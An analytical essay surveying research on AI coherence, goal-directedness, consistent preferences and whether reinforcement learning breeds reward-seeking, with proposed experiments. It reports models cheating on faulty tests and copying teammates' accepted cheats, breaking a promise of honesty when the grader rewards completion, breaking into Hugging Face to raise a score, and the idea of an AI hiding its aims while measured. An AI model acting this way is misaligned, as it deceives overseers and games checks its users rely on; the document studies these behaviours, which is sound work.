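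RobertM also objected to treating bias as a sign of misaligned goals. The small models that imitated the optimising program missed the bottom of the bowl because they weren't good enough at the job, not because they had a different goal. Similarly, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. These failures would all count as bias, although the most likely explanation is a lack of skill.

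A commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that variation can be the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player picks at random because opponents can exploit any pattern, and someone using a model for creative writing wants a different story each time. This is a good reason to be careful about applying the measure to tasks like these, but it doesn't affect the multiple-choice or programming results, because random guessing doesn't help there.

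*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a more technical problem by working through the released code. When a model names a single answer each time and its most common answer is correct, the bias disappears and the score counts the whole error as variance. A model that is right 29 times out of 30 gets an error-incoherence of about 1 on that question, and so does one that is right 16 times out of 30. If the most common answer is wrong, the score is

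(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*),

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and *g* is the share that give the correct one. Suppose a small model picks the same wrong answer 24 times out of 30 and the right one three times. Its score is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A larger model that gets the question right 27 times scores 1. Adding up over many questions softens the effect, because questions that a model rarely misses contribute little error, but it doesn't remove it.

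One commenter in the discussion defended the idea behind the measurement. They argued that if a system is very good at getting what it wants but wants the wrong thing, it should go wrong in the same way each time, because it knows the best action. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. RobertM answered that an AI hiding its aims would look friendly and incoherent for as long as people were measuring it. The first commenter thought a well-calibrated paper would have called its results extremely weak evidence. That seems about right, since a science quiz gives a system little opportunity to reveal a wrong goal.

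One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post and agreed with some of the criticism. The author said that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper did not study how many errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble one another. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

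The revision changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in many places. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent". The revised abstract keeps the prediction about industrial accidents.

The renaming matters more to the argument from usefulness than the dispute about size does. Error-incoherence compares an agent's separate attempts with one another, while self-defeat depends on how the agent's choices compare with better ones it could have made. A machine that builds a wall every morning and knocks it down every afternoon has an error-incoherence of 0, because it defeats itself in the same way each day. A careful worker who makes a rare slip, never the same one twice, scores close to 1. The finding about length still bears on reliability, because a customer with a long job usually sees only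 one attempt.

### Relative and absolute coherence

Another commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought both sides were partly right because they meant different things by "coherence". The commenter proposed the term "relative coherence" for how well an agent's parts are arranged compared with how well they could be arranged through small changes, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to combine many things toward one end.

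An agent can gain in one while losing in the other. The commenter's example is a student who learns some new theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else. The student can now solve more problems but leaves a larger share of their knowledge unused. Similarly, an infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs them quite well towards getting food and sleep, while an adult has thousands and wastes many opportunities. The remark that Google was better orchestrated with fewer than ten employees is about relative coherence.

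Suppose a workshop makes 9 tables a week and could make 10 with the same people and tools if it organised them better. A factory makes 600 and could make 1,000. The workshop makes 90% of what it could and the factory 60%, so the workshop has more relative coherence. But only the factory can fill an order for 500 tables in a week.

The argument from usefulness depends on absolute coherence, because customers pay for the tables a factory makes, not for the percentage of its capacity it uses. The argument could therefore hold even if the hot mess theory is true of relative coherence. Relative coherence matters when systems of similar ability compete. If a second factory with the same machines makes 800 tables, it can undercut the first, which then has a reason to stop wasting its capacity. A much abler system could waste a lot of its capacity and still compete with weaker ones.

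Another commenter added that removing the waste itself takes time, so an agent with limited time may get more of what it wants by staying slightly incoherent than by stopping to fix the incoherence.

Like Ruthenis, one critic in the same discussion pointed to AI companies' eagerness to raise their scores on METR's benchmark, and found it ridiculous to suggest that agents lose coherence as they gain capability. The argument is convincing about absolute coherence, since a model can't finish a long task without it, but it doesn't show how much further the same model could have got.

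### How much of its ability a model uses

Measuring relative coherence requires an estimate of what a model could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to make one. (Shah, whose objection started the argument over coherence and goals, is among the authors.) By "goal-directedness" they mean how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal that someone has given it. They define it as

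(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. A weak model can score 1 by doing its best.

In one task, the model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2 cm. To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to report a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights. If towers built from random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's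 towers 17 cm and the model's towers 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor arrangement without taking any more.

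That is self-defeating because the model had just named the better option. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues' research agents did something similar when they stopped with half their money unspent.

A model's ability was only loosely related to how much of it the model used. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the tendency to underuse ability depends more on the model than on the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what it could have achieved.

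Some of the slacking may serve another purpose, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. This gives a model a reason to stop measuring early, even though the customer then gets a shorter tower. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies, so the study's scores don't cover the kind of model that now does most long tasks.

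In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid. It chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

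Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The detours did little harm, since the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and 97% of its moves were optimal. But they were still a needless loss, and they had little to do with difficulty, because the task was easier without the door.

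Arghal and colleagues warn that poor results can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort, so they also decoded the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that rough map. A wrong turn can therefore make sense given where the map placed the goal, and a count of wrong turns overstates how often the model acts incoherently.

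### Preferences over world states

The experiments with blocks and grids tested how a model pursues a goal given in its instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences of their own, and found that more capable models have more consistent ones. The hot mess theory would suggest the opposite.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and made them choose one, then repeated the question with the order swapped. Because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and described them as states of the world, a model could not count as consistent just because some unusual preference over histories would fit its answers.

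Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for *y*, the chance that the model chooses *x* is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are consistent in this sense.

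The fit was better for larger models. If a model chose by tossing coins, a quarter of its sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the diner's pizza preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

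Preferences can be consistent without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly.

The result goes beyond what the argument from usefulness predicts. Each choice came from a separate run, so the consistency is a property of the weights, and customers had not asked for models that rank things like parrots and property rights. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of more capable models are more alike, and suggest that this is because developers train their models on much of the same text.

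*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model has one ranking plus noise. Its tests found patterns in models' inconsistent choices that noise around a single ranking doesn't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. A mix of several rankings can produce such patterns. For example, a model might use one of three rankings of A, B and C, each a third of the time: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It would then prefer A to B in two thirds of its runs, B to C in two thirds and C to A in two thirds. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each run follows a consistent ranking. Such a model could be coherent within every task and still have no stable order of preference in its weights.

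Preferences that fit a ranking well may still not affect behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and never fewer than 88.9%. But the preferences failed to work as incentives when the experiments tested behaviour instead of stated choices.

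*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is more favourable to Mazeika and colleagues. It infers preferences from what models do instead of asking them, covers a wider range of models, and again finds that the more capable ones are more coherent. It also cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent. So more capable models seem to have more consistent preferences, but how far those preferences guide their actions is unsettled.

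A customer can lose more when a model is inconsistent about the customer's own preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Suppose an AI shopping for someone judges that the person would pay $40 for a lamp and $60 for a chair. It should then pay at most $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. If it judges the exchange to be worth $35, it could buy the lamp for $40, pay $35 to swap it, and so spend $75 on a chair it judged to be worth $60 to the person.

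## Whether training on tasks produces goals that outlast them

Mazeika and colleagues found consistent preferences in models, which suggests that training can give a model more than the skills its developers wanted. If training also gives the model a motive that it brings to every task, the model could use its separate skills to pursue a single goal across tasks. Christiano expected this in 2023 and thought reward was a likely motive. Researchers have since worked out how training could produce such a motive and have begun to measure it.

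### How a disposition spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the better ones more likely. The grader is often a program that runs tests, or another model that reads the answer. Training strengthens the reasoning that led to a good score along with the actions. Suppose a model repairs a program after writing "the customer's orders are getting lost", and in another attempt repairs it equally well after writing "the tests probably check this". Both attempts get the same score, so training doesn't favour either line of thought.

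A line of thought gains on its rivals when it goes with higher scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, gives a formula for how fast this happens under GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Let *s* be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let *a* be how far those attempts score above their group's average, in standard deviations. One batch of training then raises the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

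Δθ = *k* × *s* × *a*,

where *k* is a constant for the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score *g* higher than attempts without it, then *a* = (1 − *s*)*g*, because the group's average already includes them. The increase is therefore *k* × *s*(1 − *s*) × *g*. For the same *g*, a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in one attempt in a hundred. A rare disposition can stay rare for a long time even when it pays.

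In the Beam work, behaviour relevant to safety could still change dramatically during reinforcement learning, although other developers had reported that most of it is already in place before then. Predictions were more accurate when they took into account both how common a behaviour was at the start and how much the reward favoured it.

That formula describes one behaviour on one set of tasks. To become a general motive, a disposition has to benefit from practice on many kinds of task. If a developer divides 10,000 practice attempts equally among ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. A disposition that helps with all of them, such as working out what the grader wants, also gets some benefit from the other 9,000 attempts. If a tenth of the practice on each kind carries over to every other kind, its total is 1,900. If the developer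 instead spreads the 10,000 attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets ten attempts' worth of practice and the general disposition gets about 1,009.

With *N* kinds of task, and a fraction τ of practice carrying over, the general disposition gets

1 + τ(*N* − 1)

times as much practice as the local habit. In the example, more variety raises this ratio from 1.9 to about 101 without any extra computing.

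Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes in measurable terms the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and have tested it on different models and training pipelines.

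The prediction depends on how well the alternatives carry over. If a fraction σ of the practice in ordinary programming skill also carries over, the ratio becomes

(1 + τ(*N* − 1)) / (1 + σ(*N* − 1)),

which levels off near τ/σ as *N* grows. If programming skill carries over as well as reasoning about graders does, variety gives reward-seeking no extra practice at all.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, follows the competition in more detail. It sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and tracks how well each kind scores, how fast it improves with practice, and how much of that improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by scoring higher from the start, provided the alternative doesn't improve too quickly, or by starting level and improving faster. In the simulations with many environments, reward-seeking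 took over when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

These results assume that reasoning about reward improves scores on average and generalises at least as well as direct skill. They also assume that getting better at a task doesn't improve the attempts that reason about reward. The post itself calls this last assumption probably pretty unrealistic. A commenter argued that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill. A model that has worked out what the tests check must still write the code, so training might achieve more by improving its programming than its reasoning about tests. The commenter added that arithmetic also generalises well, though it isn't reward-seeking.

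The arithmetic example is a serious problem for the inference from "varied training favours general dispositions" to "varied training favours reward-seeking". Checking one's work and asking what the user is trying to achieve are also useful almost everywhere, and customers would welcome both. Reward-seeking clearly outperforms these habits mainly on tasks where the grader and the customer disagree, because serving the customer loses points there. How much reward-seeking a training run produces should therefore depend on how often its graders are wrong, as well as on how varied the tasks are.

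The mechanism isn't specific to reward, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seekers plausible also make a whole family of "fitness-seekers" plausible. These are, roughly, systems that aim at whatever lets their own traits survive selection. One such system might aim at staying in use. In the argument from usefulness, customers do part of the selecting, so they would keep this system as long as it did good work wherever they could check.

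### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, as Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model hacks its reward when it scores well through actions its designers did not intend. A well-known example is an AI that steered a boat in circles in a racing game, collecting points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of reward, so it wasn't seeking one. A reward-seeker, by contrast, reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. It may notice that it could copy the expected test answers into its program, conclude that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem honestly, as the user asked.

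We therefore can't tell from finished work whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what scores well.

They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The choice is purely a matter of style. If *R* is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

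*R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (To combine results, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead of plain rates, since a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.)

The method needs a conflict between the grader and users. In a preliminary version, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. When the documents described two parties with conflicting wishes, the method identified which party each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks. Putting the conflict in the prompt would have been simpler, but models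 can recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 did so, and wrote the code that users preferred.

The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with another party. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the model favored one over the other changed little.

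In another test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and had to break that promise to complete the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time. This suggests that its honesty after reading them depended on what the grader rewards, and would disappear if that changed.

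Training a model in a narrow bad habit may also give it a wider one. In the same kind of test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader favoured, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, or the implanted beliefs may have influenced its behavior less. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That is too strong a claim about reinforcement learning in general, but it may be true of the most capable models. There are signs of it outside OpenAI. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor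 of the model's internal activity found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

As evidence that the motive generalises badly, Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a high score. Training had surely never rewarded them for doing that, so a habit, which can only repeat what has worked before, would not have helped. A model that looks for whatever raises its score can find a method nobody has seen.

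But a model can have the same motive in every task without having a goal that spans them. If the model that writes bids for two rival contractors is a reward-seeker, each run tries to get a high score for its own bid. Improving one bid still hurts the other, so the runs have no common outcome to work towards. They would have one if the model cared about its total reward over all runs, or wanted control of the grading process. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seekers might eventually try to seize that process, but their measurements don't distinguish this wider ambition from a concern with the current run's score.

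### Cheating that spread through shared records

A disposition can also form after training, while the weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

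Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

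Vaid tested whether the cheating would carry over by giving agents a new problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

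So the cheating continued after the task but hardly beyond the run. This is good evidence that what a model has just read can change its dispositions, but it gives little reason to think the model has a goal of its own. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their reasoning. After reading a single sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such sentence. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

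A developer could make such a disposition permanent by training the next model on the accepted work. Vaid notes that whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour is an open problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Differences in training may partly explain this. If so, training can also give a model a disposition to stay honest when its teammates are not.

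### Lessons that stay where training put them

If general dispositions formed easily, developers who tried to create one would usually succeed, but they often don't. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of improving the conduct of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

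The lessons closest to the test did not carry over best, perhaps because training on a narrow set of cases can reinforce a habit that fits only those cases, as in the example with ten kinds of task. Advising a stranger about a dilemma calls for reasons, which can apply in situations that look quite different. This explanation fits the results, but others might too. For example, the advice may have covered a wider range of situations.

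In a December 2026 piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey concluded that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from people who can look inside the models.

Developers could create a general motive by accident even while they keep failing to create a general character on purpose. This would be surprising, but training gives the motive more practice. Honesty is relevant to only some training tasks, whereas reward-seeking can help on every attempt that a grader scores. The poor results of character training are therefore better evidence against a lasting desire for knowledge or resources, which would be useful on only some tasks, than against a lasting interest in what graders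 reward.

Agents also lose goals that people explicitly give them. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. How well a model keeps to its task depends a good deal on the setting, since the same model, while running a vending machine, once tried to report its fees to the FBI. Every model in the paper drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer.

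A strong goal in the weights should make agents drift in the same direction whatever goal they started with, whereas a habit of continuing patterns makes them drift wherever the recent text leads. These results therefore count against a strong hidden goal in the models of that time. They are less informative about a weak goal that affects behavior only when an opportunity comes up.

### Caring about what happens after the run

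In late 2025, 1a3orn observed that models don't look for further tasks. A researcher replied that some tests had systematically varied the set-up and still found preferences that extended beyond the current run. According to the researcher, neither obedience to instructions nor confusion could fully explain those preferences.

1a3orn and the researcher can both be right. 1a3orn claimed that models don't like completing tasks "in a strategic sense", while the researcher claimed that they have at least some concern for what comes after a run. That concern could influence a choice somebody gives a model, yet be too weak to make the model look for such choices or arrange its own future work.

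The researcher also asked whether training models on longer tasks would make them care about more distant outcomes, and thought that a model working for several weeks would need to. That is right for the length of the task. A model with a month-long task must care on Monday about what it will need on Friday. Habits such as keeping good notes or protecting its access to the files would help on nearly every long task, so varied training should spread them.

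It is less clear whether such goals end with the task. If each training attempt stops when the task does, no score depends on what the model would have wanted next. Such training neither rewards nor penalises a lasting wish to keep access to the files, so the model may happen to learn a habit that ends with the task or one that outlasts it. Developers could train the model directly to respect a limit on the task's duration by continuing some attempts after the work is finished and scoring whether it hands back what it no longer needs.

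### Telling a habit from a goal

Suppose a model has learned to repair faulty programs, and does it well. It may be repeating a habit, seeking a high score, or pursuing a goal about the world, namely that software should work. All of these lead to the same repairs as long as the grader rewards repairs and somebody uses the programs. An experiment has to break those connections one at a time:

| Change | Habit of repairing | Reward-seeking | Goal of working software |
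|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards long comments, while users still want repairs | Repairs the program | Writes long comments | Repairs the program |
| The grader rewards repairs, but nobody will ever run the program | Repairs the program | Repairs the program | Has no reason to repair it |
| The model comes across a fault in a program outside its task, and fixing it would lower its score | Usually leaves it | Leaves it | Tries to fix it |

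Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to create the beliefs about graders and users, because a model that reads about an unusual grader in its prompt may suspect a test. They would also need to start each trial in a fresh run, with no notes from earlier ones. Otherwise a model might carry a way of working from one trial to the next, as Vaid's agents did, and look as if it had a goal in its weights.

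A model that only follows instructions would behave much like the one with the habit. Christiano's test of changing the request should distinguish them. If someone asked for a bug to be put in a program for trainee programmers to find, an obedient model would add one. A habit of repairing bugs would make a model less likely to comply. So would a goal of working software, unless the model thought that better programmers would be worth one broken program.

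A model with a goal of its own might also seek reward for the sake of that goal, for instance to avoid retraining that would remove it. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too. To find such a model, researchers could teach a model that nobody will use a certain score to train models or choose between them. A model that seeks the score for its own sake would still pursue it, but one protecting another goal would no longer have a reason to, and its behaviour on the scored task might show what that goal was.

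Real models will probably give mixed results, with more reward-seeking on programming tasks, where graders have scored them most, than in ordinary conversation. Changes between versions would then be more informative than any single score. Developers could train two copies with the same amount of computing, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and run the experiment on both. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts more reward-seeking in the second copy. If that copy also started fixing programs outside its task, even when this lowered its score, training on varied tasks would have produced a goal about the world that no grader was designed to reward.
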